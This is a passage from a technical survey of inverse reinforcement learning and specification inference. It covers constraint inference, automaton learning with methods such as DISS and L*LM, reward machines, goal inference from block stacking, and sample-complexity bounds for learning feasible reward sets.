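The algorithm computed q for 172 candidates, about 18 percent of the class, and took about 95 seconds. It recovered the drying rule exactly. The formula in the paper puts "once" inside an "and", which the printed grammar does not allow, but the grammar does contain an equivalent:

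H( (¬brown S blue) ⇒ ¬yellow )

In words, a robot that has not been on brown since it was last on blue is never on yellow.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe the gain over brute force as about 5.5-fold, roughly the ratio of 930 to 172. The saving in time is somewhat smaller. At 0.4 seconds each, the 172 values of q account for about 69 of the 95 seconds. If the remaining 26 seconds stayed the same, brute force would take about four times as long as the algorithm. The 95 seconds appear to exclude building the graph, which the algorithm takes as input.

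### Where the saving runs out

The algorithm still visits every candidate. There are 6.9 × 10¹⁰ four-state automata over the grid's colours, so counting the demonstrations each one accepts would take 19 hours at a million candidates per second. With five states, it would take about a century. Vazquez-Chanlatte later grouped the algorithm with other methods that enumerate candidates.

Using a narrower class of formulas can save as much computation as a clever search method. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) compared formula templates on demonstrations by human volunteers. With a looser template, the program checked nearly 10 times as many formulas and took 15 times as long, but it found the same specification for each set of demonstrations as it did with the stricter template.

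The class also has to be finite, with at least some known implications. The graph can be incomplete, because a missing implication only means that the learner may compute q unnecessarily. For the related problem of finding formulas that always hold while a system runs, *Inductive First-Order Formula Synthesis by ASP* (2026) groups formulas by the parameters of a template and takes the order from those parameters, which avoids comparing formulas in pairs.

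The saving shrinks when many candidates are incomparable. For example, the 64 rules "never enter tile 1", "never enter tile 2" and so on form a large anti-chain. Demonstrators obey most of these rules because they never go near most tiles, so the learner has to compute q for nearly all of the rules. For the 930 candidates and five demonstrations, the theorem guarantees fewer than 930 values of q only if the largest anti-chain has at most 185 members. More demonstrations weaken the guarantee because they allow more distinct totals.

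A prior can cancel the saving altogether because, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia warn, it can overpower any structure in the likelihood that helps the search. Suppose that 8 of 10 demonstrations satisfy two nested candidates with q values of 0.05 and 0.06. The smaller candidate scores 19.1 and the larger 17.6. If the larger has a much shorter description, a prior that favours short descriptions can easily reverse this ranking, but the algorithm has already skipped the larger candidate. This conflict is hard to avoid because the preference for small specifications that makes skipping possible also causes overfitting, which the prior is meant to counter. The order still provides a bound, since the larger candidate's likelihood score cannot exceed the smaller one's. The learner can therefore skip the larger candidate if, even with the smaller one's likelihood score, its prior would be too low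 for it to beat the best candidate so far.

The argument also fails for the causal model. In the experiment with six demonstrations, the single failure occurred because the robot could not dry off in time, so the robot seems to have avoided lava in all six. If so, "avoid lava" and the specification that accepts every trace both accept all six demonstrations, but "avoid lava", the smaller specification, scored −22 and the larger one scored 0. Vazquez-Chanlatte explains that when moves can fail, a specification has to make the agent's actions look both better than the alternatives and not too risky. Removing traces helps with the first, while adding traces helps with the second. The skipping rule is therefore safe only with the older closed form.

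### Inferring what is forbidden

Inferring constraints is a related problem with so many candidates that checking each one is impossible. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) assume that the learner knows the reward, such as a preference for short routes, and has to infer which states, actions or features the agent must avoid. For example, a general driving model might allow speeds of up to 500 km/h. If every demonstration on one road stays below 100 km/h, a speed limit explains this better than a complicated reward does.

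The method uses the maximum entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues. A constraint rules out some routes and scales up the probabilities of the rest. If the ruled-out routes had total probability u, each demonstration that obeys the constraint becomes 1/(1 − u) times as probable. Suppose the unconstrained model gives a total probability of 1/2 to routes that cross a certain tile, and none of ten demonstrations crosses it. Forbidding that tile makes each demonstration twice as probable, and the ten together 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable.

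Each extra constraint makes the set of permitted routes smaller, so, as before, adding constraints never lowers the likelihood as long as no demonstration breaks them. If nothing else limits which constraints can be added, the explanation with the highest likelihood is that everything the demonstrators did not do is forbidden.

Scobee and Sastry could have penalised large sets of constraints, but then the learner would have to compare all the combinations. Their test grid had 81 tiles, eight moves and two coloured features, which makes 91 single constraints and about 2.5 × 10²⁷ combinations. They therefore add one constraint at a time:

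1. Use the planner to predict behaviour under the constraints found so far.
2. For each remaining single constraint, compute the probability that a predicted route breaks it.
3. Among the constraints that no demonstration breaks, pick the one with the highest probability.
4. Stop if adding it would bring the predicted routes only slightly closer to the demonstrated ones, as measured by the KL divergence. Otherwise add it and return to step 1.

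Step 2 takes a single forward pass for all the constraints, so the learner needs to plan only once for each constraint it adds, however many it considers. The pass resembles the one that Ziebart and colleagues use for feature totals, but it records whether a route has visited a tile rather than how often.

### What the greedy method guarantees

Choosing the best set of constraints of a given size is equivalent to maximum coverage, the NP-hard problem of covering as much as possible with a fixed number of sets. The greedy method can choose wrongly when constraints overlap. Suppose two constraints each rule out a different 30 percent of routes, and a third rules out 40 percent, half of which the first also rules out and half of which the second does. The greedy method picks the third constraint first and reaches 50 percent with its second choice, but the first two together rule out 60 percent.

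Scobee and Sastry prove that after i rounds, the greedy set rules out at least

1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i

of the probability that the best set of i constraints would rule out. This is 75 percent for two constraints and 70 percent for three, and it never falls below 63 percent.

The guarantee is weaker when expressed as likelihood. If the best pair of constraints rules out 99 percent of the probability, it makes each demonstration 100 times as probable. The theorem guarantees only that the greedy pair rules out at least 74 percent, which makes each demonstration at least 3.9 times as probable. The theorem also doesn't show that the chosen constraints are real.

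In the grid test, with 100 simulated demonstrations, the method found constraints of all three kinds, and the ones it selected matched the true ones. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move the agent would hardly ever have made because it was travelling from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low stopping threshold, the predicted routes matched the demonstrations closely, but many of the inferred constraints were false.

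Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on recordings of 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle in the middle of the floor. They first learned a reward from walks without the obstacle, then looked for forbidden squares, each one foot wide. The method detected the obstacle but did not mark every square of it, though the squares it marked made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three squares that the obstacle did not cover.

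The method never selects a constraint that any demonstration breaks, so one careless demonstration can make it miss a real constraint. Specification inference tolerates such errors better because it allows the demonstrator to fail some of the time.

### Constraint inference in 2026

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) keeps the greedy search but drops the assumptions that the reward is known and that all demonstrators want the same thing. In its test, one simulated expert prefers grass and another prefers rocks, and neither may enter water. The learner receives 20 unlabelled routes. It repeatedly estimates which expert produced each route, adjusts the two rewards, and adds constraints that both experts obey.

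On a five-by-five grid, the new method inferred constraints with a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a successor to Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for a neural-network method. If each tile counts as either forbidden or allowed, these errors correspond to about one, six and nine wrong tiles out of 25. The new method took 2.4 times as long as the successor method and about a thirteenth as long as the neural-network method.

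Modelling two kinds of expert probably accounts for little of this improvement. When Shah and colleagues limited their method to a single reward for all the routes, the average error over 50 runs was 0.027, compared with 0.023 for two rewards. That difference is small given how much the runs varied. Learning the reward instead of fixing it in advance may matter more. The method still marks some harmless tiles as forbidden because neither expert visited them.

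When a robot's movements are continuous, the learner has no list of single constraints to choose from. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) instead represents the constraint as a neural network trained by gradient descent. The method first learns a local model of the robot's movements from safe demonstrations, then uses it to generate similar movements that would have earned more reward. Since the expert did not make these movements, the learner treats them as evidence of what is forbidden. In simulations, this approach recovered constraints more accurately and led to safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from fixed recordings, without needing any recordings of unsafe behaviour.

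All three methods infer constraints that depend only on the current state and action, so they could not learn the drying rule without added memory. Constraints in temporal logic can refer to the past, but learning them again requires a search over formulas.

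## Generating candidates from the demonstrations

The lattice algorithm needs a finite list of candidates, but there are infinitely many automata over the grid's colours because an automaton can have any number of states. A person watching the robot would not need a list to guess the rule. If the robot falls into water and then passes up a short route to the charger to step on a brown tile, an obvious guess is that a wet robot must visit brown before it recharges. The methods in this section likewise use the demonstrations to decide which candidates to try.

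### From a detour to a label

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) developed a method of this kind for automata, *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (DISS). Their example uses the eight-by-eight grid, where the wind has a 1 in 32 chance of pushing the robot down at each move. The robot tries to move left, but the wind pushes it into water. It then steps onto a brown tile and continues downward. Suppose the learner's current candidate is "avoid lava and recharge", which does not explain the visit to the brown tile.

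DISS repeats four steps:

1. Choose a small automaton that agrees with all the labels collected so far. At the start there are none.
2. Use the planner to predict how an agent with that task would behave, and find the points where the demonstrator's choices are surprising.
3. Pick a path that departs from the demonstration at one of these points. It should be one whose label under the current automaton, success or failure, makes the demonstration more surprising than the opposite label would.
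4. Add the path to the collection with the opposite label, and return to step 1.

These labels are conjectures that nobody supplies, and a later label replaces an earlier one if they conflict. The planner can be any that handles the causal model, such as the one based on decision diagrams.

The surprise of a demonstration is −ln of its probability for an agent pursuing the candidate task. An automaton cannot change by a small amount, so the surprise has no slope with respect to the automaton. DISS uses the slope with respect to values instead. At each point k along the demonstration, the robot could have departed from it, by choosing another action or because the wind behaved differently. Let Vₖ be the soft Bellman value of all the departures at that point. These values determine the probability of every demonstrated action, and the surprise changes smoothly with them:

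slope at k = Σ [ p(i, k) − p(j, k) ]

The sum is over the demonstrated actions, each leading from a point i to a point j. p(x, k) is the probability that an agent pursuing the candidate follows the demonstration from x to k and leaves it at k.

Suppose a robot following "avoid lava and recharge" goes from the water tile straight to the charger 80 percent of the time and to the brown tile 20 percent. From the brown tile, it continues as the demonstrator did 90 percent of the time. The demonstration from the water tile onward then has probability 0.18 and a surprise of 1.71. The table gives the slopes for the two points of departure.

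| Point of departure | Contribution of the detour | Contribution of the next action | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tile | 0.8 − 0 | 0 − 0 | 0.80 |
| Brown tile | 0.02 − 0.1 | 0.1 − 0 | 0.02 |

The large slope at the water tile means the demonstration would be much less surprising if the alternatives there were worth less. DISS therefore simulates an agent that departs from the demonstration at the water tile and takes a path that the candidate accepts, then labels that path a failure. The path is likely to go straight from water to the charger. If the next automaton rejects such paths and the robot takes them only 10 percent of the time, the surprise falls to 0.21. With a 15-step horizon, the water tile also had the steepest slope in the original example.

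The learner should label a path with a negative slope as a success. The completed demonstration has a slope of −0.82 here, but the candidate already accepts it. Negative slopes also occur where the demonstrator took a risk. A robot's choice to walk beside lava in a wind is less surprising if an accident would not be a failure, so DISS may label a path where the wind blows the robot into the lava as a success. Another demonstration may later correct that label.

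DISS picks the point of departure at random, favouring steep slopes. (A minus sign in the printed pseudocode would favour shallow ones, contrary to the paper's explanation.) DISS then samples the path from the behaviour the planner predicts, because relabelling a likely path has more effect than relabelling an unlikely one.

### Letting a solver find the automaton

After the reduction from specification inference to IRL, DISS makes a second reduction, which turns learning from demonstrations into a series of problems with labelled examples. Finding the smallest automaton that fits such examples is NP-hard, but satisfiability (SAT) solvers often find it quickly when it is small.

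The solver takes the problem as a logical formula. For an automaton with n states, one variable for each pair of states i and j and each colour c records whether c takes the automaton from i to j. Another variable for each state records whether it is an accepting state. The formula requires every state and colour to lead to exactly one next state, and every labelled sequence to end in a state that matches its label. The program tries n = 1, then 2, and so on, until the solver finds a solution. With five states and four colours, 105 variables can describe any of the 3.1 × 10¹⁵ possible automata, but the formula also needs variables to track each example's path through the automaton.

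Suppose there are four labels:

- yellow: success
- blue, brown, yellow: success
- blue: failure
- blue, yellow: failure

An automaton with one state fails because it treats every sequence alike. Two states are enough if the automaton starts in an accepting state, moves to a rejecting state on blue, returns on brown, and stays where it is on yellow. The two states mean "dry" and "wet", so the solver has found a fact about the past that the robot must remember for the task, although nobody programmed the learner to record it.

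The automaton is still wrong, because it accepts a robot that recharges while wet and dries off afterwards. Labelling "blue, yellow, brown" as a failure rules this automaton out. The solver adds states only when the labels require them, and no two-state automaton fits all five labels, so it adds a third state for permanent failure.

The solver lists the 20 smallest automata that fit the labels, and DISS picks one at random, favouring smaller ones. DISS also removes plain tiles from each path and merges repeated colours, so a 15-step path becomes a short sequence such as "blue, brown, yellow". This keeps the solver's problem small but biases the choice towards automata that do not count steps.

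### Two experiments with uncertain labels

A conjectured label can be wrong. Even a sensible one can make the search worse, because the new automaton may also treat many other paths differently. DISS therefore uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate. It measures each candidate by

energy = size of the automaton's description + surprise of the demonstrations

so the lowest energy corresponds to the highest posterior probability under a prior that favours short descriptions. If a new automaton raises the energy by d, DISS accepts it with probability exp(−d/T), where the temperature T falls steadily from about 100. Halfway through a run of 100 iterations, DISS accepts an increase of 10 about 82 percent of the time. In the last iteration before the end, it does so less than 1 percent of the time. Every ten iterations, the search returns to the labels of one of the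 best automata so far.

In 2021, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested DISS on two versions of the grid problem. In the first, the learner had to find the whole task among all automata over the four colours, using two complete demonstrations, one that went directly to a charger and one that included the fall into water. In the second, the learner already knew that it had to recharge and avoid lava, and had to learn the drying rule from a single unfinished demonstration.

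DISS found a probable automaton for the drying rule in fewer than six iterations. For the whole task, the energy fell sharply at about 15 iterations, when DISS found an automaton in which touching lava is a permanent failure. In both experiments, DISS found better automata in fewer iterations than either a search that tried automata in order of size or a version of DISS that chose points of departure uniformly at random. The next table gives the running times.

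| Method | Whole task, two demonstrations | Drying rule, one unfinished demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| DISS | 542 seconds | 353 seconds |
| DISS with random points of departure | 764 seconds | 464 seconds |
| Automata in order of size | 617 seconds | 820 seconds |

These times cover complete runs, not the time taken to reach a good answer. Most of the time was spent planning for each new automaton, and DISS needed fewer plans because it revisited the same automata more often than the alternatives did. The number of iterations is therefore the fairer comparison.

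The best automata required a wet robot to visit brown before yellow, but they did not fully match the true task. They differed from it mostly in which sequences they counted as a success after the robot had visited one particular kind of tile. On this map, with 15 steps, an episode is effectively over when the robot reaches the leftmost tile of that kind. The demonstrations therefore gave the learner almost no evidence about what should happen afterwards, and many of the competing automata had exactly the same energy.

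DISS also must detect when two actions are interchangeable. For example, a robot in a corner may stay put whether it tries to move left or down. If the demonstrator chose left, DISS could treat "down" as a departure and label the resulting behaviour a failure, even though it is identical to the demonstration. The proposed remedy initially treats all the alternatives at each point as the same, and separates two of them only after some candidate automaton gives them different values.

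### Labels from a language model

The labels can also come from a source that has partial information about the task. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi et al., 2024) combines DISS with a language model that is given a description of the task and answers simple questions about it, such as whether visiting red and then blue would be acceptable.

In each DISS iteration, the solver finds two small automata that fit the current labels, and the program looks for a colour sequence that one accepts and the other rejects. The program asks the language model about this sequence, and the model must answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". A definite answer rules out at least one of the automata. If the answer is "unsure", the program adds no label and asks a different question. After a fixed number of questions, DISS evaluates the resulting automaton against the demonstrations and conjectures another label.

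The test used two demonstrations on the windy grid and the model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, with up to 32 questions per iteration. Without questions, the method is ordinary DISS, and none of these runs found an automaton with energy as low as the true one's before the iterations ran out. This is a worse result for DISS than the 2021 paper might suggest. The final energy tended to be lower when the program could ask more questions, and many of the runs with questions recovered the true automaton exactly.

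The demonstrations were still useful when the description contained every rule, since the search took 5 to 15 iterations to find a good automaton. When the description omitted the drying rule, the version with the SAT solver did almost as well, because DISS could infer the rule from the detour.

Letting the model answer "unsure" improved the results. Without that option, it sometimes reasoned that it could not tell but gave a definite answer anyway, which added rules to the automaton that neither the description nor the demonstrations supported. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also tried the classic algorithm L*, which asks about sequences to work out each transition of the automaton. It did no better than the solver and often did worse. They attribute this to L* asking less useful questions, which leave more room for harmful mistakes. The comparison was not quite even, because L* cannot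 handle "unsure", so the program gave it "no" instead.

When they asked language models for a complete automaton, the structure seemed random. That finding is from early 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. The 2026 system by Parac and Ardon, described in the background section, has a language model write an entire reward machine. Asking short questions still has an advantage, because the solver always returns a valid automaton that agrees with the known examples.

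### Inferring memory from changes in behaviour

The labels in DISS are guesses, but a learner with better information can give the solver constraints that are certain. The reward-machine method of Shehab and colleagues gets these constraints from pairs of histories that end in the same place but after which the agent behaves differently. The solver looks for the smallest machine that ends in different states after the two histories in each pair. Once the machine's structure is known, ordinary IRL can find the rewards, using features based on the machine's states and the facts it takes as input.

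A learner that sees only short histories might miss a difference that appears later. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length

|S| · u²

are enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper bound on the number of machine states. To see why, imagine running the true machine and a wrong one side by side in the environment. There are at most |S| · u² combinations of environment state and two machine states, so a longer history must repeat a combination. Removing everything between the repetitions gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination. Any pair of histories that reveals the error therefore has a shorter pair that also reveals it.

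This bound is usually far above what the learner needs. In one test, an agent on a 16-tile grid patrolled four rooms in a fixed order, a task that requires a machine with four states. The bound is 256 steps, but the learner needed only six to recover the machine, apart from the names of its states. When a hallway connected the rooms instead, the learner needed nine because the agent took longer to reach the later rooms.

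Even six steps gave 168,341 pairs of histories that had to lead to different states. Under the assumption that it doesn't matter how long the agent stays in a room, the number of pairs fell to 7,264 and the solver's time fell from 7 seconds to 0.8. The journal version of *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) extends the tests to a robotic arm with continuous states and to data from experiments with mice.

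In April 2026, Shehab and colleagues removed the assumption that the learner knows which tile belongs to which room. The solver must also assign a label to each tile, and the constraints apply to sequences of tiles, which are far more numerous than sequences of rooms. At a depth of nine steps, the patrol task produced about 414 million pairs of histories, taking up nearly 25 gigabytes.

Most of these pairs add no information, so the learner can choose which histories to ask about. It starts with six steps, which left 1,152 possible solutions in this test. It then looks for two longer histories that lead to the same machine state in about half of a sample of the solutions and to different states in the other half. If the agent behaves differently after the two histories, the solutions that put them in the same state are wrong. Of the 1,152 solutions, 36 were the true one under different names,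 so five perfect halvings would have left only those 36.

In practice, the learner queried up to 250 pairs at each additional depth. With a sample of 200 solutions, it reached the correct set by depth 13 in 96.6 percent of 30 trials. It stored 292,000 pairs instead of 414 million and took about 59 minutes instead of two hours. Most of the 59 minutes went into solving the initial six-step problem.

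Both methods assume that the agent follows the maximum entropy policy exactly and that the learner can find out the agent's action probabilities after any history it needs. The 2026 method shows that well-chosen questions make the search feasible, provided someone can answer them.

### Rules that continuous robots must follow

Robots that move continuously also have to follow rules that depend on past events. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) infers such rules as temporal-logic formulas. The learner already knows the agent's reward, as in Scobee and Sastry's constraint inference, and assumes that the demonstrations never break the rule.

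The method alternates between two programs. A reinforcement learner looks for the highest-reward behaviour that satisfies the current formula. A genetic algorithm then looks for a new formula that every demonstration satisfies and that as many of the learner's trajectories as possible violate. It also fits numerical thresholds, such as the minimum distance from an obstacle, and penalises long formulas.

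The reinforcement learner's trajectories take the place of labelled failures. If the learner can get a high reward by cutting through a blue region and no demonstrator does so, there may be a rule against it. The next candidate formula forbids that shortcut, the learner finds another, and the process repeats. As in the earlier methods, a finite automaton tracks the formula.

One task required a point robot to always avoid red regions and to avoid blue ones until it had visited a green one. The method recovered a nearly equivalent formula from 20 demonstrations. The formula required distances of 0.205 from red and 0.267 from blue, while the true rule required 0.2 and 0.25. The other tasks included wiping a surface and inserting a peg into a shallow hole, with 100 demonstrations each.

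In new environments, robots using the learned formulas broke the true rules less often than robots using any of five other methods. Robots using those methods broke the rules in more than 85.9 percent of episodes. The only exception was one method on the wiping task, where the robot often got stuck at the start. None of the five methods explicitly represents rules about the past, so the comparison mainly confirms that memory is necessary.

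The peg task shows that a good formula does not guarantee good behaviour. With a different tilt of the hole, the robot broke the true rule in 63.3 percent of episodes, though usually only slightly. An episode counts as a violation if the robot breaks the rule for even one step, and the reinforcement learner weighs violations against reward. When Cho and colleagues tested one learned formula per task, an average of 7.8 percent of the trajectories that obeyed it broke the true rule. Most of the violations on the peg task therefore seem to come from the controller, not the inferred rule. A real robot arm also inserted the peg at three new angles, after about four hours of training for each.

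Another approach builds the automaton directly from the demonstrated sequences. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) starts from state-merging algorithms, which arrange the sequences in a tree and combine states when the evidence suggests that the sequences continue from them in the same way. The result is a probabilistic automaton, which attaches a probability to each transition and to stopping in each accepting state.

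A person must state the safety rules in advance. The algorithm enforces them throughout the merging, because combining two states can create dangerous sequences that nobody demonstrated. For example, an underwater robot may have to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order without touching coral. The algorithm learns the automaton from demonstrations of this task, but a person supplies the ban on coral separately.

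The probabilities represent the operators' preferences. If most operators visit the shipwreck first, that order gets a higher probability, and a planner can weigh it against the extra energy it takes. The planner treats the fish as an opponent so that the robot completes the task wherever they swim. In tests with several robots and tasks, the automata never permitted unsafe behaviour, and the resulting strategies always completed the learned task.

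This method doesn't have to solve a planning problem for each candidate automaton during learning, but it ignores what the demonstrator could have done instead. DISS could infer the drying rule from one unfinished demonstration because it compared the detour with the shorter route. Merging relies on patterns in the sequences, so it needs enough demonstrations for those patterns to appear.

### Guessing a goal from partial progress

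A partly completed task can also suggest what the agent will do next. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, a 2024 study of people guessing which word someone is spelling with lettered blocks, turns this idea into an algorithm and also reduces the computation needed to plan for each possible word.

Ten blocks can form about 59 million arrangements, so finding the best move from every one of them would take a long time. The model assumes that the person stacking the blocks plans only a limited distance ahead. For each goal, a search algorithm takes at most B steps to estimate how far each available move is from completing the word. Better moves are more probable, but mistakes are possible. The cost of exact inference is then proportional to

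G · B · T

where G is the number of possible goals and T the number of observed actions. With 807 words, a budget of 100 and 12 actions, this is 968,400 search steps. Limited planning removes the large cost per goal but leaves the number of goals, which can itself grow exponentially with the number of blocks.

The algorithm proposes goals by completing partial words, so it doesn't have to list every possible goal. If the blocks already spell "ink", a simple statistical model of English spelling may propose "pink". The algorithm weights each proposed word according to how common it is and how well it explains the actions so far. It then divides this weight by the probability of proposing the word, so that words aren't favoured just because they are proposed often.

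If the next action puts "t" on top of the "p" block, the weight of "pink" falls, because a person who wanted to spell it would now have to remove the "t". A program that only completed words might still propose "pink". The algorithm keeps a small number of proposals, discards the unlikely ones and adds new ones after every action.

The study compared the algorithm's guesses with those of 100 participants in 16 scenarios, with 50 participants per scenario. The available blocks could spell between 145 and 807 English words, and the algorithm kept 2 to 50 samples. The table compares the algorithm with exact inference over all the words and with word completion alone. Overlap with human guesses is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they share no words.

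| Method | Overlap with human guesses | Probability given to the true word | Variation between runs (standard deviation) | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 0.31 | 0.153 | 0 | 7.31 |
| 2 samples | 0.35 | 0.177 | 0.218 | 0.08 |
| 50 samples | 0.34 | 0.178 | 0.049 | 0.95 |
| Word completion alone, 50 samples | 0.32 | 0.146 | 0.035 | 0.003 |

With two samples, the algorithm is about 90 times as fast as exact inference and just as accurate on average, but a single run can be very inaccurate. With fifty samples, it is much more consistent and still more than seven times as fast as exact inference.

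The differences in overlap are small, and two halves of the human participants overlapped by 0.44, so the algorithm does not fully explain how people guess. The clearest evidence that people consider whether actions are rational comes from scenarios where some word completions would have been irrational. In those scenarios, the overlap was 0.39 for two samples, 0.31 for exact inference, and at most 0.34 for word completion alone.

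Depending on proposals also has a drawback, because the algorithm can give no weight to a word it has not yet proposed, however well that word explains the actions. In one scenario, someone was spelling "chump", but the first moves made "jump" and "hump" seem more likely. Exact inference gave "chump" a substantial probability after ten actions. Most people did not think of the word until the last judgment point, after twelve actions, and the algorithm with two samples usually missed it as well.

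## How much data is needed and what stays undetermined

Guided proposals and the other shortcuts described so far save computation, but a learner with unlimited computing power could still infer the wrong objective. It may have too few observations to estimate, for example, how often the robot slips. Or several objectives may explain the behaviour equally well, and more observations of the same kind will not help. Computation time, the number of observations needed, and whether any number of them could identify the objective are separate problems, and a method that solves one may not help with the others.

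### The set of rewards that fit

Theoretical work on data and ambiguity starts from the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal, including the all-zero reward. For episodes with a fixed horizon, Metelli and colleagues use an explicit formula for these rewards:

rₜ(s, a) = Vₜ(s) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₜ₊₁(s′) − Aₜ(s, a)

Vₜ(s) can be any number, except that it is 0 once the episode is over. The penalty Aₜ(s, a) is 0 for the actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for the rest. For example, if the expert goes east on the last move and V is 0.5 there, going east has a reward of 0.5, and each other direction can have any reward up to 0.5.

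The reward is ambiguous because the formula leaves both V and the size of the penalty open. Changing V moves reward between earlier and later steps without changing which policies are best. The penalty can vary because the expert's choice of east shows only that the other directions are no better, not how much worse they are.

### How many observations the set requires

A learner that knows the transition rule and the expert's policy can write down the whole set without any more data. If it has to estimate the transition rule, its version of the set will be slightly wrong. Metelli and colleagues count two sets as ε-close if every reward in either set has a counterpart in the other that differs from it by at most ε for every state, action and time step. In their main analysis, the learner knows the expert's policy and can pick any state, action and time step and observe what happens next.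 Even with this generous access, they prove that in the hardest environments, getting ε-close with probability at least 1 − δ takes a number of observations at least on the order of

H³ · S · A / ε² · ( ln(1/δ) + S )

Here H is the horizon, S the number of states, A the number of actions, ε the allowed error in rewards that lie between −1 and 1, and δ the allowed probability of failure.

The proof uses environments where most actions lead to a good or a bad state with equal probability, but one action makes the good state slightly more likely. The agent then stays where it is for up to H steps, so a difference of about ε/H in probability changes its total reward by about ε. Detecting a difference that small takes around (H/ε)² observations, and the learner may have to do this for every state and action at every time step. The S inside the bracket comes from actions that can lead to many different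 states. The feasible set includes rewards that depend on the probability of reaching each of these states, so the learner has to estimate all of those probabilities.

For a windy grid with 64 tiles, four moves and 15 time steps, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the theorem's constants give a bound of about 1.3 million observations, or roughly 330 for each combination of tile, move and time step. If the transition rule stays the same throughout the episode, H³ becomes H² and the bound falls to about 170,000. These figures are for the worst environment of this size, so the windy grid may need far fewer.

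Sampling every combination equally often matches the bound up to constants and logarithmic factors, but those factors are large. In the same example, the theorem for this method guarantees success only after about 5 × 10¹¹ observations. The theory is therefore more useful for estimating how the data requirement grows than for estimating its size.

Restricting which rewards are allowed can make the set of rewards that fit the expert's behaviour unstable, so that a small estimation error changes it greatly. Suppose the expert's action reaches a good tile with probability 0.501 and a bad one otherwise, while the alternative reaches each with probability 0.5. If rewards depend only on the tile, the good tile must be worth at least as much as the bad one. Estimating the expert's probability as 0.499 reverses this conclusion, and even a smaller error can do so if the true probability is closer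 to 0.5. Metelli and colleagues show that similar jumps occur if rewards must stay the same over time, or if the expert's actions must beat the alternatives by a fixed margin. Many of the linear methods described earlier use rewards that depend only on states, but this result doesn't invalidate them because they look for one reward or policy, not the whole set.

### Is it harder than ordinary reinforcement learning?

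Outside a simulator, a learner can rarely choose its state freely. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* considers learners limited to recorded episodes, and learners that explore while the expert shows what it would do in each state they reach.

The paper uses an error measure that suits these conditions. For each reward in the set, it compares how much a given policy would earn under that reward and under its estimate, which is built from the same V and A. The comparison averages over the states the policy visits, so errors on tiles it rarely reaches have little effect, whereas Metelli and colleagues count an error on any tile in full.

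By this measure, IRL needs little more data than ordinary reinforcement learning. With complete recordings of the expert, and accuracy measured on the expert's own policy, the number of episodes needed is at most on the order of H³S²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. For a learner that explores for itself, the bound is H⁴S²A/ε², and the results are accurate for all policies at once. The bound for recorded data is similar to the one for offline reinforcement learning with a known reward, apart from an extra factor of up to S for covering all the rewards together. The lower bounds depend on S and A in the same way as the upper bounds only when there are no more states than actions. With 64 tiles and four moves, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 16, as well as some powers of H.

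The algorithms apply the pessimism described earlier to rewards by lowering the estimated reward of any action with few observations, so that the estimate is very unlikely to exceed the reward it approximates. However, the learner needs more episodes when the recordings cover less of the states and actions a policy reaches, and the guarantee no longer holds if the recorded agent never tried some of them.

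### Large state spaces

All these bounds grow with the number of states S, which is enormous if a state is, say, a camera image. Reinforcement learning theorists often deal with this by assuming a linear MDP, where both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in d known features. The amount of data then depends on d instead of S. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that this assumption is not enough to make the feasible set learnable from few observations.

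Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove that the data needed can grow with the number of states even when the reward depends on a single unknown number. In their example, each episode has one decision. Going left has the same unknown reward θ in every state, and going right has a reward of 0. If the expert always goes left, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If it goes right in even one state, both actions must be equally good, so θ must be 0. A learner has to see the expert's choice in every state to tell these cases apart, so with a million states it needs a million observations.

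The difficulty comes from treating a reward that almost fits as completely wrong. Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace membership of the set with a measure of how badly a reward fits:

non-compatibility of r = best possible total under r − expert's total under r

The feasible rewards are exactly those that score 0. In the example with a million states, let θ be 0.8 and every starting state be equally likely. An expert that goes right in one state loses 0.8 millionths on average, so a learner that misses this state makes almost no error.

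The learner's task is now to decide whether the non-compatibility of a given reward is below a threshold. An algorithm called CATY-IRL does this as follows:

1. Explore the environment without any reward, and collect enough data to plan for whatever reward comes later.
2. Given a reward, compute its average total over the demonstrations.
3. Use the exploration data to estimate the best possible total.
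4. Subtract one from the other and compare the difference with the threshold.

In a linear MDP, this takes on the order of H³d/ε² · ln(1/δ) demonstrations and H⁵d/ε² · (d + ln(1/δ)) episodes of exploration, up to logarithmic factors. Neither depends on the number of states, S. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm with threshold ε accepts every feasible reward and rejects every reward whose non-compatibility is above 2ε.

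For small state spaces, Lazzati and colleagues also calculated how many more episodes exploration takes when the reward is not known in advance. Exploring for one fixed reward takes on the order of H³SA/ε² · ln(1/δ) episodes. When exploring for all rewards, the factor ln(1/δ) becomes S + ln(1/δ). With 64 states and δ = 0.01, that means about 15 times as many episodes if the constants are equal. They prove that ordinary reward-free exploration has the same lower bound.

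CATY-IRL checks rewards but doesn't search for them, and each check still includes a planning run.

### What no amount of data can settle

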